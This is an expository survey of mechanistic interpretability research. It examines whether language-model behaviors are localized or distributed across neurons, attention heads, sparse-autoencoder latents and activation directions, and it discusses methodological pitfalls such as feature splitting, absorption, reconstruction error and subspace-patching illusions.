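Low reuse is a problem for any study that ranks units by their average effect over many inputs. A unit's average effect is the share of inputs on which it matters, multiplied by its average effect on those inputs. A neuron that has a large effect on 1% of inputs can therefore have the same average as a neuron that has a very small effect on all of them.

Two hypothetical networks each have 1,000 neurons, whose additive effects produce a total logit difference of 3. In the first, the output for each input depends on ten neurons that contribute 0.3 each, but the ten vary from input to input. In the second, the output for every input depends on all 1,000 neurons, which contribute 0.003 each.

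| Measurement | Ten neurons per input, varying | All neurons, every input |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of each neuron | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Ablate the top ten neurons for this input | 3 | 0.03 |
| Ablate the top ten neurons for another input | 0.03 on average | 0.03 |

Both networks look distributed if we examine only the averages, but in the first, each answer is highly localized and only the task as a whole is distributed. Whether "the behavior" is localized therefore depends on whether the term refers to one answer or the whole task.

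Reuse would be low in both networks, so it can't distinguish them. It would be low in the first because the important neurons change, and in the second because tiny differences or noise would decide which neurons rank highest. Li and Subramani fixed the size of each prompt's circuit at 10% in advance and ablated only the units shared across prompts, so their figure of 3.9% is compatible with both networks. Ablating each prompt's own top neurons, then those of another prompt from the same task, would distinguish the two, as described in the second and third rows of the table. Oskin found that eight units at the final position were typically enough to produce a token in GPT-2 small, which suggests that individual predictions can be much sparser than the task average.

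Taking the intersection across inputs can also discard components that the behavior depends on. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches for attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble the speech of people with aphasia, as judged by a classifier. For Wernicke's aphasia in GPT-2 XL, the search found 244 heads on a task about Cinderella and 188 on a task about a sandwich. The sets shared 92 heads, 2.4 times as many as chance would predict, but removing only those 92 didn't produce the target aphasia on either task. The same was true in all seven pairs of sets that shared any heads. Removing every head that appeared in either set also failed in this case, perhaps because the extra damage pushed the answers past the target.

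### Hallucination neurons

The search method can also cause inconsistent selection. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that a tiny fraction of neurons both predicts and influences hallucination (false or unsupported answers). They had Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, answer each question ten times. They kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the contributions of 348,160 neurons. The classifier used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and drives most of them to exactly zero. This left between two and nine neurons with nonzero weights, depending on the model and dataset.

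Prediction worked well on two of the three datasets. In Gemma, the probability that the classifier ranked a wrong answer and a right one in the correct order was 0.81 for general trivia and 0.97 for biomedical questions, but only 0.63 for ordinary web searches. Cavus and colleagues then applied a five-step protocol:

1. **Correlation with other neurons.** An L1 penalty tends to choose one of several near-duplicates more or less arbitrarily. Of 22 neurons selected across the three datasets in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in size with some neuron that the classifier hadn't selected.
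2. **Stability.** They resampled the training data and repeated the selection. The resulting sets overlapped by 0.45 to 0.69 on average, below their threshold of 0.7.
3. **Another penalty.** An L2 penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons instead of choosing one. Only 0–25% of the original neurons also ranked at the top under this penalty.
4. **Random neurons.** They compared suppressing the selected neurons with suppressing random ones from the same layers.
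5. **Other datasets and models.** No neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than chance, while the biomedical and web-search sets shared none.

The first three steps suggest interchangeable neurons at least as much as different mechanisms. The classifiers transferred between datasets even when their neurons differed. The one trained on web searches scored 0.81 on biomedical questions, although the two sets had no neurons in common. So a signal related to hallucination seems to be available in many neurons, and each search for neurons picks a few of them.

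The evidence that the selected neurons cause anything is weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Suppressing them lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, but suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as much. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. The significance test compared suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model intact, not with suppressing random neurons.

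The direction of the effect is also odd, because if these neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should have made the answers more accurate. Cavus and colleagues didn't check whether the intervention harmed other abilities, so slight general damage could explain the whole result. They name this check as the most important next step.

### Attention heads that only some tasks need

The strongest case for localization in this group of studies is by Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Ablating every head separately is slow in a model with a thousand heads. They instead switched off a random 1–5% of the heads, measured accuracy on a small set of questions, and repeated this 100 to 200 times with different heads. They then fitted the equation

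$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ lists the accuracies, each row of $\Phi$ records which heads were off, and $x$ contains the estimated effect of each head. The fit uses an L1 penalty, on the assumption that only a few heads matter. It also assumes that their effects roughly add up, so heads that back each other up could escape it.

Zeroing the five attention heads whose removal was estimated to do the most harm lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by 23 to 61 percentage points across six Llama and Qwen models. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. Few claims of localization rest on such a large difference. An independent study of arithmetic had already identified two of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that one attended mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

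The study includes a random control only for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing five random heads lowered that model's GSM8K score by about 6 points, compared with 41 for the selected heads. For the other five models, the small losses on general benchmarks at least make it unlikely that removing the selected heads broke them altogether.

It also compares tasks, but the detailed results can't reveal a double dissociation because they omit how the math heads affect code, swearing or rhyming, and how the heads for those abilities affect math. The four general benchmarks are multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, so a head that mattered for writing long answers could have produced the same pattern. This is unlikely for math in Llama-3.1-8B, because intervening on the same heads lowered accuracy by 60 points on arithmetic problems with fixed answer choices, but there is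 no such check for code. In Qwen2.5-7B, head L0H25 is on the lists for both math and rhyming, so it is very unlikely to be specific to either.

Bair and colleagues also exclude heads they call universal before testing specificity. Ablating one such head, L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered the average math score by 81 points, almost to zero, but it also ruined performance on code and general benchmarks. Excluding universal heads is a reasonable way to find specific ones. The study therefore shows that specific heads exist, but it doesn't show that math depends mainly on them. The smallest breaking set for math in this model contains only L1H29, which isn't specific to math.

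Zeroing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered arithmetic scores in the two larger Llama models. In the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, it cut GSM8K accuracy from 33% to 10% but arithmetic only from 52% to 50%. Because the method measures accuracy over a whole dataset, it can't show whether each problem uses the same heads. There is some evidence that the heads supply more than a constant signal, unlike the neurons in the capital questions. Replacing the five heads' outputs with averages in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by 36 points, nearly as much as zeroing them did. If the signal were constant, averages should have done little harm.

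Keeping the task-specific heads and ablating most of the others gave poor performance, so the five heads are not a sufficient set. Some of the computation happens elsewhere, and $s$ could be large. The five heads are still a small and fairly specific breaking set, if losing half the accuracy counts as breaking the behavior.

### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

A head can be necessary and specific without carrying the operation the prompt requires. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested for this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The first step followed the ablation method of Bair and colleagues, but scored each head by how much ablating it damaged the target question type, minus the largest damage to any other type. This search found a cleanly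 selective set of up to five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and question type.

In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to questions about clock times by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head. Many papers would call it a head for time arithmetic without further tests.

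Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, as it should if the head carries the operation. But copying the activation from another subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.34. The activation evidently carried a good deal of other context from its original prompt, and the operation added no detectable effect. This may be because the head is in the first layer, where its input contains little more than the tokens themselves.

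In the main comparison, no head that mattered while the model was reading the prompt showed a clean transfer, either because the same kind of control ruled it out or because there was no effect. Quirke ran all the controls in about 8 of the 15 model-computation combinations. Arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B was different because the dominant head, L23H12, mattered at the answer positions, not the prompt positions. In further tests, its damage to written answers wasn't specific to arithmetic. This head isn't among the five that Bair and colleagues list for GSM8K in the same model, though word problems and short sums may well need different heads.

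These failures count against the heads only to the extent that the method can detect a transferable operation when one exists. Quirke tested it on two cases where it should have succeeded. An activation pattern known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The second condition is closer to the main experiment. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a transferable state formed in only one of three training runs. In that run, the method switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for a random vector. Both successes involved the residual stream, not the output of single heads. The results are therefore good evidence that necessity and specificity don't guarantee a transferable operation, but much weaker evidence that the models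 have no such operation in other heads, in the MLP blocks or in several components together.

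## Sparse dictionary features as the unit

Sparse dictionary features come from a second round of training, whereas heads, neurons and edges are parts of the model itself. The number of features behind a behavior therefore depends on how researchers trained the dictionary as well as on the model, and it can make the behavior look more localized or more distributed than it is.

### One direction across many neurons

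Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and represents "this text is in French" by raising all of their activations slightly. The feature's direction is a vector of 100 entries, each 0.1, which has length 1. When the feature has the value 5, each neuron's activation rises by 0.5. A later layer can recover the value by multiplying each activation by 0.1 and adding the results, which gives 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.

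Setting one neuron to zero lowers the reading only to 4.95. If the behavior survives as long as the reading is at least 2.5, any 50 neurons are sufficient and breaking it takes 51 ablations. So $s = 50$ and $b = 51$, as in the dense case. If the unit is a direction, then $s = b = 1$, which is also a correct description of the network.

Features can share neurons without superposition. A second feature could use the same 100 neurons with alternating signs (0.1, −0.1, and so on), and each feature could still be read without interference from the other because their directions are perpendicular. But 100 neurons allow only 100 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition begins when there are more than 100 features, because some of their directions must then overlap.

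*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, their directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature is read by projecting onto its direction. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel out and nothing can recover them. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together.

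### Training a dictionary

The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Let $x$ be a layer's activation vector at one token position. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe a simple version, in which the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z = \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

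and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The encoder turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, $z$, most of which are zero ($c$ is a learned offset). The decoder multiplies each number by its own direction $d_i$ and adds up the results. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages using many entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries for each token. Researchers often call the entries of $z$ latents, because it is unclear whether each one corresponds to a feature that the model uses.

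A transcoder has a similar form but reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's *output*. Its latents therefore describe steps in a computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads the residual stream at layer $i$ can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output at layer $j$ is

$$\hat{m}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i W_{\text{dec}}^{i \to j},$$

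leaving out constant terms. As *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) points out, an ordinary transcoder is the special case that allows no contributions between layers.

### Why a small count needs a baseline

SAE training forces the description to be sparse whatever the model does, so finding that a few latents explain a behavior doesn't show that the behavior is localized. Li and Subramani tested Gemma-2-2B using SAEs with about 100 active latents per token in each layer, or about 2,600 across 26 layers, compared with 239,616 MLP neurons. Only latents that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts could receive a nonzero score, which left between 10,700 and 31,100 candidates per prompt before any effects were compared.

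One baseline is to train the same kind of dictionary on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. Each SAE used at most 32 latents per token, so the latents were equally sparse for both by construction. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained ones', and automatic descriptions of the latents were about as accurate. The scores were most similar in the larger models.

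Latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models, but mostly kept responding to one or a few in the random models. Tests with known answers can also distinguish trained networks from random ones. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs trained on a chess-playing transformer could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random transformer.

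A random model has no learned behavior, so these experiments can't compare how many latents a behavior depends on in the trained and random models. A closer baseline would be to pick two arbitrary output tokens in the random model and count how many latents it takes to reproduce the difference between their logits. If a few were enough there too, a small count in the trained model would be weak evidence of localization.

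Another control keeps the trained model but restricts what the dictionary can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the encoder or decoder at random values, or kept the decoder's directions close to their random starting points. The restricted dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Score | Fully trained | Restricted |
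|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The rest of each restricted dictionary still learned from the data, so the scores aren't those of a completely random method. At least one test does show a difference between restricted and trained dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that on the IOI task, a dictionary with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones when researchers tried to control the answer by editing a few latents.

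Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the dictionaries the correct size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reconstructed 71% of the variance. So a dictionary can use the right number of latents per input and still fail to recover most of the features.

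### Neurons at equal faithfulness

The number of sparse features that explain a behavior is more informative if we compare it with the number of neurons needed to explain the same behavior. The best-known comparison uses subject-verb agreement, where a model should continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues found about 100 features explained most of this behavior in Pythia-70M, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The behavior seemed localized in features but much less so in neurons.

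*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and traced the neurons' apparent disadvantage to two choices. Earlier work had counted the coordinates of each MLP block's output, which come after a weight matrix that mixes the neurons together. Counting the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Changing the method for ranking units from integrated gradients (the basis of EAP-IG) to RelP closed the remaining gap.

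With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness on held-out prompts, and ablating them did almost as much damage as ablating every MLP neuron. So $s$ and $b$ are both at most about 200, out of roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, and agreement counts as localized in neurons too. SAEs on the MLP outputs did about equally well, so the small count isn't due to the dictionary.

This result covers only MLP neurons, and the attention heads kept working normally. Arora and colleagues also replaced each ablated neuron's activation with its average, so the 200 neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, but not everything the model needs to produce a verb.

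In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. Dictionaries may still be easier to interpret, since dictionary latents scored higher than neurons for automatic descriptions in a benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe. But ease of interpretation is separate from how many units the behavior needs.

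### Splitting one feature into many latents

A large number of latents doesn't show that a behavior is distributed either. Some features have more than one dimension. Models seem to arrange the months in a circle, for instance, and a circle needs a plane. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an SAE sometimes has to split such a feature. Suppose the feature has $d$ dimensions and the SAE can use at most $k$ latents at a time to represent it, with $k < d$. If the feature's values cover at least a small patch of directions, the number of latents $N$ must satisfy

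$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the length of the feature's vector, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed, and $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

For a circle, $d = 2$. With only one latent active at a time, the exponent is 1, so reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many latents. On a circle of radius 1, keeping the error within 0.1 requires 16 lines through the center, and keeping it within 0.01 requires 158. If two latents can be active together, two perpendicular directions reproduce every point exactly.

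Splitting is unavoidable when a feature has more dimensions than active latents available to it. SAEs often allow dozens of active latents per token, but all the features present at that token share them. In a test on artificial data, lowering the limit from 64 active latents to 32 raised the number of latents that carried 90% of a 16-dimensional feature from 32 to 647. The number stayed near eight for a four-dimensional feature.

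The L1 penalty can also favor unnecessary splitting. For a point on the circle halfway between two perpendicular directions, using both directions gives a penalty of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, while using one latent that points straight at it gives a penalty of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding directions can lower the loss even when the existing ones already span the feature. Their proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

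In Mistral-7B, they selected 77 SAE latents that responded to the names of months. They then trained a dictionary whose units are small groups of directions, and removed from the residual stream everything that lay in the subspace of one group. The total probability of month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, whereas removing the subspaces of comparison groups left it at 84.7% or higher. The month names look distributed if we count latents, but one small subspace has a large and fairly specific effect. (It isn't a complete breaking set, since the model still gave month names a probability of 41%.)

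It is unclear how much of this happens in large dictionaries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found that SAEs could use dozens of latents to cover a single circle. In a simulation where adding latents to one common feature kept reducing the loss, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. But when the points varied in their distance from the center as well as their angle, the SAEs didn't split them across dozens of latents. The paper leaves open which case is closer to real models.

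### Absorption

A dictionary can also represent part of a feature within a more specific latent, which researchers call absorption. Suppose one latent represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the second latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, the first can stay inactive without making the reconstruction worse. In the simplified case that Shi and colleagues analyze, this reduces the sparsity penalty on such words from 2 to 1.

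In one example from Gemma-2-2B, a latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". Ablating the latent specific to "short" lowered the score for the correct letter by more than 6 relative to the incorrect letters, while no other latent had an effect larger than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the general first-letter direction from that latent.

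Absorption therefore distorts both the count of latents and the result of ablating them. Someone who ablated only the "starts with S" latent would miss the first-letter direction's effect on "short". In this example the same direction explained the effect, but someone who searched many words beginning with S might find a long list of word-specific latents and conclude that the model has no general representation of the first letter. Across a larger set of dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity.

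### The count depends on the dictionary

If dictionaries were converging on a fixed set of features, we might expect the number of latents in use to level off as the dictionaries grew. Shi and colleagues report that in a four-layer language model, this number kept growing with dictionary size for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. The number of components in a decomposition of the same model's weights stayed roughly constant.

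*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend at any particular number of active latents. The paper presents this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

The number of latents also depends on the SAE's training objective. Shi and colleagues found that, in one layer, an SAE trained to reconstruct activations used 593 latents for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, while one trained partly to preserve the model's output used two. Ablating that direction after the first token hardly changed the output, so most of the 593 latents represented something that had little effect on behavior.

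Bereska and colleagues suggest a count that gives less weight to rarely used latents. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one of them splits into ten equal parts, the raw count rises to 13 but $F$ rises only to 7.1, so splitting still affects $F$, but less than it affects the raw count. $F$ also describes everything a layer represents, so we would still need to find out which features a particular behavior depends on.

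### What the reconstruction leaves out

No dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly. Circuit studies usually add the error, $x - \hat{x}$, back in so that the model behaves exactly as before. Li and Subramani, for example, computed the error on the clean prompt and kept it fixed throughout. The error then counts as one unit or isn't counted at all, although it is a vector that could contain any number of features.

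A set of latents that works only with the error terms in place is not a small sufficient set by itself. This matters for the agreement circuits with about 100 latents. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give a fitted formula for the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary with $n$ latents:

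$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The formula never falls below 18.6%, although that limit is an extrapolation, not a proven minimum.

The share of variance is also a poor guide to the share of behavior. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on concepts in which a component with 6–7% of the variance had most of the causal effect. Swapping that component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector. An unexplained 20% of the variance could therefore account for almost all of a behavior or almost none of it. Replacing the error terms with those from another prompt would test this directly.

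### One node for several layers

Suppose the MLP blocks in layers 3 to 9 all respond to the same signal, and each supplies a seventh of a feature's total output. Separate transcoders for each layer would give seven latents. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single latent that reads the signal at layer 3 and writes to all seven layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) presents the single latent as an advantage, because the seven latents would represent conceptually the same computation.

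The graph is smaller, but the behavior still uses the weights of seven MLP blocks, and the single node doesn't show how those blocks work together. With blocks as the unit, $s = 7$ and $b = 1$ if the model needs all seven contributions, and $s = 1$ and $b = 7$ if any one is enough. Ablating the cross-layer latent removes all seven contributions at once and breaks the behavior in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a jointly distributed computation from a redundant one. Ablating the contributions layer by layer could distinguish them.

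A cross-layer latent may also skip steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder turned the model's multi-step circuit into a sum of shallow ones. For example, if A activates B and B activates C, a latent for A can write C's output directly. The output is right and fewer latents are active, but the graph leaves out B, which the model depends on. According to the project's longer write-up, common sparsity penalties can favor such shortcuts, and there is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

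Shi and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders in an 18-layer model. Switching to cross-layer transcoders shortened the average path through the graph from 3.7 to 2.3 steps. It also reduced the share of influence passing through error terms from 63% to 39%, so the cross-layer version explained more. The paths could be shorter because the cross-layer version merges repeated work or because it skips intermediate steps. Ablating a supposedly unnecessary step in the original model would help distinguish these explanations.

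A transcoder can preserve a network's output without settling whether a behavior is distributed or localized. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* found that ordinary and cross-layer transcoders did about equally well when they replaced MLP blocks in an image model. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, gives a similar example using a small network that computes absolute values. The network needs only two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones, but a transcoder can learn to match its outputs by a different mechanism.

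Dictionaries that cover several layers can also make a feature look *more* distributed than it is. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders, whose latents can read from and write to several layers. The sizes of the latents' output directions were spread evenly across the layers, but on average only one or two layers determined whether a latent was active. Both measurements are useful, but the first describes where a latent writes and the second describes which layers activate it.

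### Interpretable features with no effect

The examples that activate a latent most strongly often have something in common, so the latent seems meaningful. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, in which people looked for patterns in sets of such examples. They found patterns in 80% of the sets for individual coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but only 14% of random sets of sentences. A convincing description of what activates a direction is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that direction.

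Statistical tests can rule out some coincidences. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) examined the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M and found that 129 carried information about the sentiment of film reviews, after correcting for the number of latents tested. But the model might not use that information, and the study didn't ablate any latents to check.

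*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested latents causally in a toy network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. Every feature had a latent whose direction closely matched its own. But 2 of the 22 matching latents in a well-trained dictionary, and 17 in a poorly trained one, were never active when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. Bal also tested 83 concepts in an existing SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a closely matching latent, and one of those latents had no effect.

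Some of the failures occurred because the network stored two features in opposite directions. The usual matching score ignores signs, so a latent can match a feature while pointing the opposite way. A ReLU keeps such a latent at zero, so ablating it has no effect, but researchers can still steer the network by adding or subtracting its direction. As with the edits to attention heads that Wang and Veitch studied, successful steering doesn't show that the unit had any effect in the intact model.

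A feature may affect the output through a latent other than the one tested, or through the error term, so finding that a latent has no effect isn't evidence that the behavior is distributed. Tests of sufficiency therefore need to ablate the errors along with the latents outside the chosen set.

### What a dictionary result should report

Random initialization also affects which latents a dictionary learns. Shi and colleagues report that, for two small dictionaries trained with different seeds, 94% of the latents in one had a reasonably close match in the other. In another experiment, the latents that reappeared carried most of the useful signal. The unstable ones lay mostly in smaller subspaces that reappeared as a whole, so two dictionaries can recover the same subspace but divide it into different latents.

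To use the number of latents as evidence, we therefore need several other measurements:

| Measurement | Why the count depends on it |
|---|---|
| Dictionary size, with results for at least two sizes | A larger dictionary may split or absorb the same features |
| Number of active latents per token | It limits how many units can take part |
| Reconstruction error and its effect on the behavior | The error may contain an uncounted part of the mechanism |
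| Effect of ablating the chosen latents, and of ablating everything else | These tests are needed to estimate $b$ and $s$ |
| Agreement between seeds, for latents and for subspaces | The list of latents may change while the subspace stays the same |
| Number of neurons needed for equal faithfulness | The behavior may be just as sparse without a dictionary |

Suppose a behavior depends on 10 latents in a small dictionary and 80 in a larger one. If the 80 directions lie mostly in the same low-dimensional subspace, and ablating that subspace breaks the behavior, splitting is the best explanation for the increase. If they span many more dimensions, and the behavior survives when a few are removed but fails when only a few are kept, the behavior is probably distributed at this level. If the behavior survives even when all 80 are removed, the next thing to check is the error term.

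## Directions and pieces of the weights as the unit

Researchers train a sparse dictionary to describe everything a layer represents. When they care about only one variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, they can skip the dictionary and look for the direction that encodes that variable.

### Finding and patching a direction

The simplest method is a difference of means. Average the activations over sentences with plural subjects, subtract the average over sentences with singular subjects, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction $v$. To patch it, take the activation $h$ from the run you want to change and $h'$ from another run, and compute

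$$\tilde h = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v.$$

The activation now has the other run's value along $v$ and is unchanged in every perpendicular direction. For a subspace with several dimensions, the patch is $\tilde h = h + PP^\top(h' - h)$, where the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors.

A difference of means depends only on the activations, so later layers may not use the direction it finds. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the direction to control the output. The experimenter starts with a simple hypothesis about the model, which predicts an answer $c_k$ for each patched run. As Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe it, training keeps the model's weights fixed and minimizes

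$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p(c_k \mid x_k, \tilde h_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the prompt and $\tilde h_k$ the patched activation. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the model gives the predicted answer.

### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace of a component's activations can produce the expected change in a behavior even when the component contributes nothing to that behavior.

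Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The horizontal one is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later component reads it. The vertical one is always 0, but if it rose, later layers would make a plural verb more likely. Makelov and colleagues call the horizontal direction causally disconnected and the vertical direction dormant. Patching either coordinate alone does not change the output.

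We now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a plural sentence with activation (1, 0) into a singular one with activation (−1, 0). The values along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ and the activation becomes (0, 1). The vertical coordinate rises to 1, and the model switches to a plural verb. Copying the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the verb singular. DAS would choose the diagonal because no other direction gives more control over the output.

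Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the IOI task. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small pass on which of the two names came first, and the Name Movers use this to attend to the right name. The team ran DAS on the residual stream after layer 8 and on the neurons of that layer's MLP block, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Makelov's team then removed the disconnected part of each direction. For the MLP block, this is the part that the output matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect the Name Movers' queries.

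| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP block, a single direction has a large effect even though replacing the whole activation slightly helps the model, as in the two-coordinate example. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed.

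In the most informative control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore almost no evidence that the block learned to carry the information.

The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit facts at nearly every layer. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by changing the MLP activation along one direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated almost all of the effect. So an edit can create a pathway in a block that never stored the fact.

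### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. In their view, a patch that uses this part reveals something true about the network's geometry.

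Their main example is a three-unit network from Makelov and colleagues. It copies its input to units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at zero, and outputs twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 3 carries the signal to the output. But if we remove the part of unit 3's direction that the output ignores, patching what remains has only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject unit 3.

By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction, an equal mix of units 1 and 2, keeps 40% of its effect and does better than unit 3. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss of effect, but in this network it restores the full effect for both directions. Neither version of the test identifies the illusory direction here. The output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer can affect it, and every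 direction has the same remaining part after rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since the model gets over 90% of them right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component that reliably shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it flips few answers. That is a fair defense of their measure, but the results from the whole-activation patch and the random weights also count against the MLP direction, so the case against it doesn't depend on the measure.

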